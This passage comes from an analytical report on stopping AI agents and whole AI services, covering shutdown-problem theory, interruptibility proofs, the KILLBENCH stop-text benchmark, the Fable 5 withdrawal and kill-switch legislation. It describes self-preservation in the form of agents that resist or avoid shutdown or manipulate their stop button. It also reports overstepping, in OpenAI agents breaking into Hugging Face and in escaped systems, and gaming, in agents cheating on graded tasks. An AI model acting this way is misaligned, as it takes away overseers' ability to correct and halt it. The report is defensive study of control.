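Waiting is worth more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. If the person decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 1, and the agent would do better to act without asking.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the order is good, and suppose *p* is at least 0.5 and the possible gain and loss are equal. Waiting then beats acting when

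*e* < 1 − *p*.

The agent defers as long as the person is wrong less often than the agent expects to be. An agent that is 99% sure of its choice defers only to someone with an error rate below 1%. An agent that is completely certain never gains by waiting, because waiting is only as good as acting when the person is perfect and worse when the person ever makes mistakes.

That is a problem for an emergency stop, because a faulty agent may be both certain and wrong. If a fraudster has convinced the purchasing agent that an invoice is genuine, the agent has reason to treat the staff's attempt to block the payment as a mistake.

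Sometimes a machine is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

They also derive a formula for an agent whose estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(*C*).

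Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with the action's value, E means the average, and P(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess. Other things being equal, the agent has more reason to wait if it is less certain or if the person is better at telling good actions from bad ones.

Designers can't simply make an agent doubt everything, though. In the paper's simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

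*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps. The agent's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned rather than from doubt about what people want.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide alone.

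*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses a related objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Once an agent has learned all it can about what people want, it gains nothing more by asking them. If it has misinterpreted the evidence, it will be confident in the wrong goal.

Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, assuming that they can correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists when the programmers try to stop it from drugging people.

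In response to arguments of this kind, Thorstad says that an agent that cares about people's interests should treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. This is reasonable for agents that interpret requests correctly, but an emergency stop also has to work on agents that misinterpret them.

### What interruptions teach a learning agent

An agent that learns from rewards can learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the times it goes outside, it rains, and a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners care more about the boxes outside. A robot that could disable the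 shutdown button might learn to do that instead.

Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement for the agent's own choice, rather than as part of the world it is learning about. Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

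*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum covers every possible next action *a*′, so Q-learning uses the best one even if an interruption prevented it. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that actually came next.

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a supplier for a quote. Its best next action is an order worth $100, but staff interrupt the agent and it does nothing, which is worth $0. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning still credits the quote with $100. Sarsa credits it with $0, so if staff often interrupt dealings with this supplier, the agent learns to avoid the supplier. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by updating it with an action that the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

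Their proof requires the agent to have some uninterrupted experience, so the button can't always work from the start. Instead, the probability that a press takes effect must rise gradually towards 100%. Under one of the paper's schedules, this probability after *t* steps is 1 − *c* ÷ log *t*. With *c* set to 1, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but slows the learning. A company could keep a separate emergency stop that works every time, but the proof wouldn't apply to it.

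The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite world in which the agent can reach any state from any other, so it does not cover irreversible harm. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for a much wider range of worlds, but only for an idealised agent.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether its result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. This gap is serious because developers mostly use such methods when they train language models with reinforcement learning. Another open problem is an interruption that the agent can foresee, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. Even if both problems were solved, a language model may be able to plan around an interruption without having experienced one, because its training data includes a great deal about off switches.

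*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies several agents learning together. It calls installing a kill switch "no technical challenge" and says the real challenge is training an agent not to avoid it. But installing the switch is also hard when an agent has sub-agents and 40 supplier logins.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues asked how to design an agent's goals so that it accepts being stopped. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it. For an agent with a shutdown button, they set five requirements:

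1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent a press.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Designers can reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the stop button, but the right size of reward is hard to set. Suppose the agent's normal work earns it a reward of 100 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either change reduces its reward by 5 if nobody presses the button.

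| Reward for shutting down | Value of leaving the button alone | Value of making a press less likely | Value of making a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 89.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 160 | 130 | 101.5 | 153.5 |

If the agent receives a reward of 40 for being stopped, it does best by preventing staff from pressing the stop button. If the reward is 160, it does best by getting them to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. A reward of 100 gives it no reason to do either, but the right amount changes whenever the reward it expects from continuing changes.

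In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which Thorstad explains, about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Thornley makes six assumptions about how the agent chooses, including that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one.

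Thorstad disputes the assumption about tampering for cases where someone has already asked the agent to stop, arguing that an agent that cares about people's wishes would care whether it had defied them. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent to be averse to tampering.

### Making the agent indifferent

Stuart Armstrong proposed keeping the two outcomes equally valuable at all times. According to *Utility indifference*, his report was the first technical proposal for solving the shutdown problem. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent gets its normal reward *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it gets the shutdown reward *U*<sub>S</sub> plus a correction,

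*f* = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> if someone presses].

The correction in the first row of the table would be 100 − 40 = 60. The agent recalculates it for each action it considers, so it never expects to gain or lose from a press. It shuts down when told to, and it won't accept even a small loss to change the chance of a press.

The agent won't pay to preserve its ability to shut down. If a sub-agent that obeys stop commands costs $1 more to build than one that doesn't, the agent builds the cheaper one. Any loss this causes after the stop button is pressed increases the correction to the agent's utility by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to avoid it.

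The agent may also manipulate the button to avoid bad luck. Suppose it gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the toss, its expected reward is 5. But if it first builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected reward without a press is then 10, and the correction gives the agent the same amount on tails. A purchasing agent with this goal might make wild bets and arrange its own shutdown whenever it lost.

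Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the second problem, but they consider the first harder. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, responds with a safety layer. According to the paper's proofs, it gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. The proofs apply to "non-hostile universes", though, and outside forces could still break the layer. An emergency stop may have to work on an agent that an attacker has already changed.

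### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposes avoiding his theorem by training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. This removes the preference the theorem relies on. The purchasing agent would rather save $1,000 than $900 in two hours, but would have no preference between saving $1,000 in two hours and $3,000 in five.

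Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An indifferent agent would choose whichever option became $1 better, but an agent with no preference would still have none, so its preferences are incomplete.

Under the proposal's central principle, timestep dominance, the agent compares two plans separately for each possible shutdown time. It prefers one plan if that plan is at least as good for every time and better for some. Fighting a shutdown takes effort or money that the agent could have used for its task. If this makes the results worse for every possible shutdown time, the agent won't fight, even if fighting would make a later shutdown more likely.

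Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained simple agents in this way to collect coins on a grid. They measured how evenly each agent divided its runs between the possible lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. The trained agents came close to the best possible score and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

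The drawback is that the agents pass up longer runs that would be more useful. If the purchasing agent could save $1,000 in a short run or $99,000 in a long one, an agent that always chose the long run would save $99,000, while one that split its runs evenly between short and long would average $50,000. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax" and argues that whether to accept it depends on how common resistance to shutdown is.

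Cullen and colleagues are aware of the loss. The loss may be small for a purchasing agent, because the company normally decides how long the agent runs. It would matter more for an agent whose job includes keeping a service, and therefore itself, running.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining incomplete preferences with the kind of uncertainty in the off-switch game. It splits each of the agent's choices into a shutdown instruction and an ordinary action, and requires that the agent's preferences about one not depend on the other.

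### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward total can meet all five requirements in every setting where the agent can switch itself off, can tamper with its own reward, and is rewarded for some catastrophic outcomes.

Nayebi's solution gives the agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they cover deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Each score has a weight, from α₁ for deferring to α₅ for the task. If the task is worth at most *B*, the weights have to satisfy

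α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅,

along with two similar conditions for the lower scores. If *B* is 10 and the weights α₃, α₄ and α₅ are 42, 41 and 1, the right-hand side is 72.5, so α₁ could be 73. No gain from the task or from the other scores could then make up for failing to defer.

For a single round, Nayebi proves that the best policy is always to propose an action and wait for approval. Unlike in the off-switch game, this holds regardless of how certain the agent is or how often the person makes mistakes. But someone then has to approve every action, which is impractical for an agent that makes 7,200 calls an hour.

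Soares and colleagues had already argued against adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. If the agent would still gain by deceiving people, it has a reason to look for kinds of deception that the penalties don't cover. Nayebi replies that once the safety scores outrank the task, the remaining problem is the ordinary one of measuring each score accurately. This makes the problem clearer, but a truthfulness score that misses some lies would still leave the agent free to tell them.

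Nayebi also gives an upper limit on the chance of failure over many rounds when the scores are slightly inaccurate. This limit is of little practical use because it applies only if the agent values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of an immediate one. Every safety margin has to exceed 2*W*γ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per round and *W* is more than the sum of the top four weights. The smallest of those four is α₄, so *W* is more than 4α₄. One of the margins is at most α₄, so 8γ ÷ (1 − γ) has to be below 1, which means γ has to be below 1/9.

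Even with γ at 0.1, the limit grows about tenfold with each round. After ten rounds, or five seconds of the purchasing agent's calls, the limit is more than a billion times the error in a single round.

A more useful proof by Nayebi shows that no program can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether that agent will ever break the rules. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but the impossibility of a general check is another reason to prove things about the gate rather than the agent.

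### Rewarding an agent for giving up

Ordinary training can teach an agent to persist when it should stop. OpenAI found that persistence contributed to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Many agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but kept going for days because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

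If a grader gives 1 point for a solution and nothing otherwise, a system never raises its expected score by giving up, however small its chance of success. If the grader also gives 0.2 points for stopping safely, stopping has the higher expected score once the chance of success falls below 20%.

OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that do something like this. They assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded, and reward it for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI's August 2026 account of this work did not include results.

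The size of this reward is hard to get right, as with the reward for shutting down. If stopping earns too much, agents will give up on tasks that are merely difficult. Rewarding only correct reports of a broken task helps, but the developer then has to know which tasks are broken, and a task that no model has solved may still have a solution.

An agent's behavior depends on its instructions and surrounding software as well as its training. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and orchestrator.

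Stopping at a dead end is also easier than obeying a stop when the work is going well. A purchasing agent that has learned to give up on a part it can't get may still resist when someone interrupts a profitable order.

### Halting an agent with text

KILLBENCH, the benchmark in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, provides the most direct evidence on whether agents obey a stop. It tests whether text on a web page can halt an agent that is doing something harmful. The researchers used 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment and collecting personal data. They tested five models, including one without its safety training, in four agent setups.

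The researchers put the stop text on the second page each agent visited, so every agent that got that far read it. Their main measure is the share of those agents that halted immediately. They also gave 250 harmless tasks to agents using GPT-5.2, to see whether the text would stop legitimate work.

| Stop text | Harmful runs halted, averaged over models and set-ups | Harmless tasks that GPT-5.2 completed |
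|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.7% |
| Text found by an automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| String of characters optimised on another model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The highest halt rate was 98.1%, for one text with one set-up of Grok-4.3. But averaged over all the texts, the rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4. When an agent's own instructions were to ignore stop messages, the most effective text halted 16.4% of runs. The legal warning halted almost none of the runs with the model that had no safety training.

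The texts that most often halted harmful agents also stopped most legitimate work. The automated search did somewhat better than the handwritten command because it looked for text that would make a model treat its task as illegitimate. But the text it found still prevented nearly three-quarters of the harmless tasks that GPT-5.2 would otherwise have completed.

These figures are optimistic in one respect, since a real agent might never open the page containing the text. They also come from one run of each test and cover only agents that browse the web.

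In the earlier example, a single stop channel with monthly tests failed in about one emergency out of 1,200. In KILLBENCH, even the best result had a failure in about one run out of 53, and the best text failed, on average, in more than half of runs. A stop that depends on the model's compliance is therefore far too unreliable to be the only one. Text on a web page is also an unauthenticated command, so strangers could abuse it.

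Stop texts may still be useful to website owners, who have no other control over the agents that visit. The paper suggests putting them only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms and account settings, to limit the harm to legitimate agents. The manufacturer can close the gate instead, so it doesn't need stop texts for its own agent.

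## Shutting down a whole AI service

Halting the purchasing agent affects one manufacturer and its suppliers, but shutting down the AI model it runs on affects everyone who uses that model, which can be hundreds of millions of people.

The provider can refuse every request to the model, which is easier than finding each agent. But the model runs in many data centres, and customers also reach it through cloud companies that resell access, so several firms may have to act. The model's weights also remain after the shutdown, and anyone with a copy can start the model again.

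Stopping a whole service also does far more damage than stopping one agent. The purchasing agent has about 20 orders in progress at any moment. If 10,000 companies ran similar agents on one model, turning off that model would leave about 200,000 orders half-finished, and the provider couldn't settle them because the records are in its customers' logs. A backup agent that used the same model would stop too, but the manufacturer's simple fallback program doesn't use a model, so it could keep ordering parts.

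### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

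| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells officials that Amazon's researchers have got past some of Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. and disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5's return for some US organisations |
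| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own products |

(The PBS report by Sy and Hudgins dates Jassy's warning to 12 June, but other accounts put it a day earlier.)

Export controls normally restrict who may receive sensitive technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the US or working at Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A provider that hasn't collected the information needed to identify the affected users before an emergency has to cut off more people than the order covers.

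*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites one unnamed source familiar with Anthropic, who said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

Officials describe a longer dispute. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. Axios' *They screwed us* adds that a couple of weeks earlier, the government had threatened Anthropic with export controls over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios the company had ended that access without needing to be threatened, and hadn't refused to resolve the Fable problem.

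Anthropic's public objection was mainly technical. It said that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable 5 had found a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

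The technical evidence suggests this was largely a false trip, though outsiders can't check what people said in private calls. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told Sy that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

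The government may have known more than it disclosed. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though the basis for this suspicion was unclear. A short stop on weak evidence can be reasonable if the possible harm is severe, but keeping Fable 5 offline for 19 days on such evidence is harder to justify.

### What customers lost and how access returned

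The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, so customers could switch to them. The shutdown was therefore much less disruptive than losing all of Anthropic's service would have been. But an agent's instructions and tests may not work with another model, so the manufacturer should test a second model before it needs one.

Some users still objected. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter complaining that the order had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems. Neither statement measures the losses, and customers had had only three days to become dependent on the model. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year could do much more harm.

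Access returned in stages. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back first. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than the model restored after it, but a short list of known users is much easier to supervise than the public.

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own products on 1 July, while it was still working to restore the model on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Customers who used the model only through those clouds therefore had a longer outage.

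The companies and the government had no agreed stop condition for a bypass like this one. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do,
- how many different harmful tasks it works for,
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it,
- how easily someone could find out about it.

A score like this could become a stop condition if everyone agreed in advance which scores justify a warning, a restriction or a shutdown. The score would have been low in June if Anthropic's tests are right.

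### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the government a dedicated power to stop AI models, so it wouldn't have to rely on export law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. The details below come from the 13 July text on Lieu's website.

The bill covers AI systems that used more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to:

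- stop the model from producing output,
- end users' access,
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use,
- shut the system down.

The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. Moving the work would help customers most. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a graduated framework that the bill would establish, but the bill's text only tells the department to "consider" requiring one. Any emergency order would still have to be proportionate to the incident, so the department couldn't lawfully shut down a whole service over a minor problem that it could fix by suspending one account.

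After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site. This sequence is good because it preserves the evidence and doesn't rely on the company's confirmation alone.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

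Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the model, so defying an order would cost it far more than complying. The largest AI companies might be able to afford the fine more easily.

The bill's emergency stop requirement has some gaps. It requires companies to maintain the ability to stop a model but doesn't explicitly require them to test that ability. A violation caused by a technical defect wouldn't count if the company fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a company could knowingly keep serving millions of users for a month with a broken stop. The bill also has no procedure for deciding when a model may restart. The department could fill some of these gaps when it writes the detailed rules.

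### Which incidents would count

The department could issue an order only after it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
3. It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
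4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

The death and damage threshold comes too late to prevent a terminal harm, but the other three can apply before anyone has been hurt. The fourth is very broad, since an agent that misunderstands an instruction may be pursuing an unintended goal, so the proportionality requirement is the main protection against excessive orders.

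Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. That may be enough time for a careful report, but the department can't order a quick stop if it learns of the danger two weeks later. It would need another source of warnings, as it had in June.

The bill might not have applied to either the Fable 5 case or the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though its sponsors say it addresses both. Amazon's researchers found a way for people to misuse Fable 5, but the model itself hadn't resisted a shutdown or caused large losses, so there was probably no covered incident. Fable 5 also had no revenue in 2025. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude any new model, unless "such technology" means all of a company's models of that size.

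Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a different gap, exposed by the Hugging Face case. Under the bill, a covered incident has to happen outside "structured testing", but the break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The agents were arguably no longer in a test once they had escaped, since the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. Even so, the bill would apply only to companies that offer the system to others. The text on Lieu's website is dated a week before OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, which may explain why the bill fits the case so badly.

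In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

### Other bills, California and the EU

Most other proposals either concentrate on oversight before an emergency or leave the stop to someone other than the federal government.

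| Measure | What it would do about stopping AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Require audits and transparency reports | Introduced in the House; one sponsor has outlined changes |
| California's recommendations | Let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Not yet law |
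| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Require high-risk systems to have a way for their overseers to stop them | Adopted in 2024 |

The FRONTIER Act's audits and reports, described in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), could help the government detect a danger, but they don't shut anything down. As introduced, the bill would also bar states from adding substantive obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, outlined an approach that would keep more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no new bill text has followed.

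A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar developers from deploying their most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. The restriction would apply before release, when a system has no customers who could lose access.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. While the legislature was considering its successor, SB 53, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill required developers only to disclose information about this ability, not to have it.

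On 18 September 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how California could require a kill switch. The agencies had until 16 November (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order itself didn't require a kill switch (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the recommendations on 18 November. Companies would have to develop containment protocols for shutting down their models, and the protocols would have to be verified. This goes further than the federal bill, which requires verification only after a shutdown has been ordered. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges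 January Action* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

A state order could have the same side effect as the June directive. If California ordered a company to stop serving a model and the company couldn't separate Californian users from others, it might have to shut the model down everywhere.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to design them so that human overseers can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure. This protects against a fault in one system but does not let a government withdraw a model from everyone. Article 93 comes closer to that by letting the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August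 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them.

### Chips that need a licence

A legal order works only if the company that receives it obeys. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a technical alternative in which an AI chip would need an operating licence that someone had to keep renewing. A secure part of the chip would check the licence, and the chip would stop or slow down if it lapsed. This lease on computing power could work even if the operator refused to cooperate.

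With a 30-day licence, a chip could keep running for up to 30 days after the authorities decided to stop it. That might be acceptable for enforcing export rules, but it is too slow for an emergency. A one-minute licence would be fast enough, but a million chips would then need almost 17,000 renewals a second. If the licensing service failed for more than a minute, all the chips would stop, including those that hospitals and power companies relied on. Attackers would therefore have good reason to target the service.

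Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) examine this and other measures in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours preparing for a halt to AI development. They grade a measure's readiness as high if there are no technological hurdles, medium if it needs significant work, and low if it has no working prototype or important parts are still undefined.

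| Measure | Readiness | Use in a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shipments of AI chips | High | Shows where the model could be running |
| Inspecting data centres | High | Checks that the listed chips are there |
| Restricting chips at the data centre | High | Turns off a known site |
| Protecting weights from theft | Medium | Prevents copies outside the developer's control |
| Location tracking built into chips | Low | Finds chips that someone has moved |
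| Restrictions built into chips | Low | Stops a chip without the operator's help |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low | Makes stolen weights much less useful |
| Restricting personal computers | Low | Reaches copies outside data centres |

The grades are preliminary, and they concern technology rather than politics. A government could use existing methods to switch off a data centre it knew about, but it couldn't yet rely on the chips to switch themselves off. Even if factories started building chips that need a licence to run tomorrow, older chips would still work without one.

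Barnett and colleagues also consider an AI system that has already escaped. Investigators might trace it through its internet address and shut down the few data centres it was using. Cloud companies, banks and online job platforms could check customers' identities to make it harder for the system to obtain resources. If the system had spread widely across personal computers, finding every copy might be impossible. The paper lists cutting parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses as last resorts to research further. It is unclear whether these measures would work, and they could do enormous harm.

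### Weights that are already public

None of these measures can recall weights that a developer has published. Anyone may have downloaded a copy, which can run without the developer's servers or permission. Websites can remove the files and cloud companies can refuse to run them, which would stop some users, but others could keep running the model on their own machines.

The AI Kill Switch Act would hardly affect these copies, because a company can stop the model on its own servers but not on other people's. The bill might not cover a firm that published weights without also offering the model as a service at all, although the department would have to consider how companies release weights when it updated the definitions.

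Public weights also weaken the case for shutting down a private service. Anthropic said other models could do what had alarmed the government about Fable 5, and according to Sy's report, some of those models are openly available. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 inconvenienced its users without taking the ability away from attackers. A shutdown protects people much better when no public model can do what the withdrawn model can.

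Publishing weights, like sending the confidential bid, therefore can't be undone, so the decision has to come before release. In Barnett and colleagues' ratings, limiting the release of dangerous models is technologically ready, but methods for publishing a model that people can't later train to do dangerous things get a low rating.

### Who should hold the switch

Developers can act fastest because they run the servers and can see what their models are doing. But they lose revenue while a model is off, and they may misjudge the danger, as OpenAI did when it let a test continue after the 27 June alert. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that the government needs the power to act when a developer can't or won't. A government also has intelligence that companies lack and can order several cloud providers to act together.

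A government can make mistakes too, and it can use this power against companies it dislikes. Before the June order, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for certain purposes. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the same administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. A procedure with published conditions for a shutdown would make it easier to tell which motive was behind an order.

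Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. This is a serious drawback, because the government depends on companies for many of its warnings.

People who rely on a model may have no say in whether it is shut down. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the company that received an order could appeal against it, so a British hospital that lost access would depend on the company to appeal.

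Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that it follows a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. So the disagreement is more about how much evidence a government should need before blocking a model than about whether it should have that power.

That depends on how long a mistaken shutdown lasts. Suppose a model has 100 million users and losing it costs each of them $1 a day. A 19-day shutdown then costs $1.9 billion. If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, a false alarm is nine times as likely as a real one, so the shutdown is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than $17 billion of harm. If the government could find out within two days whether the danger was real, the threshold would fall to $1.8 billion.

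Stopping a whole AI service by mistake does far more harm than stopping one purchasing agent by mistake, so fewer people should be able to order it, and they should try a narrower shutdown first if that would contain the danger. Review also has to be fast. Congress could require the department to justify the order to a judge within, say, 72 hours, rather than wait for the company to appeal, as the AI Kill Switch Act does. The model would stay off until the judge ruled, so a delay in court couldn't restart a dangerous system.
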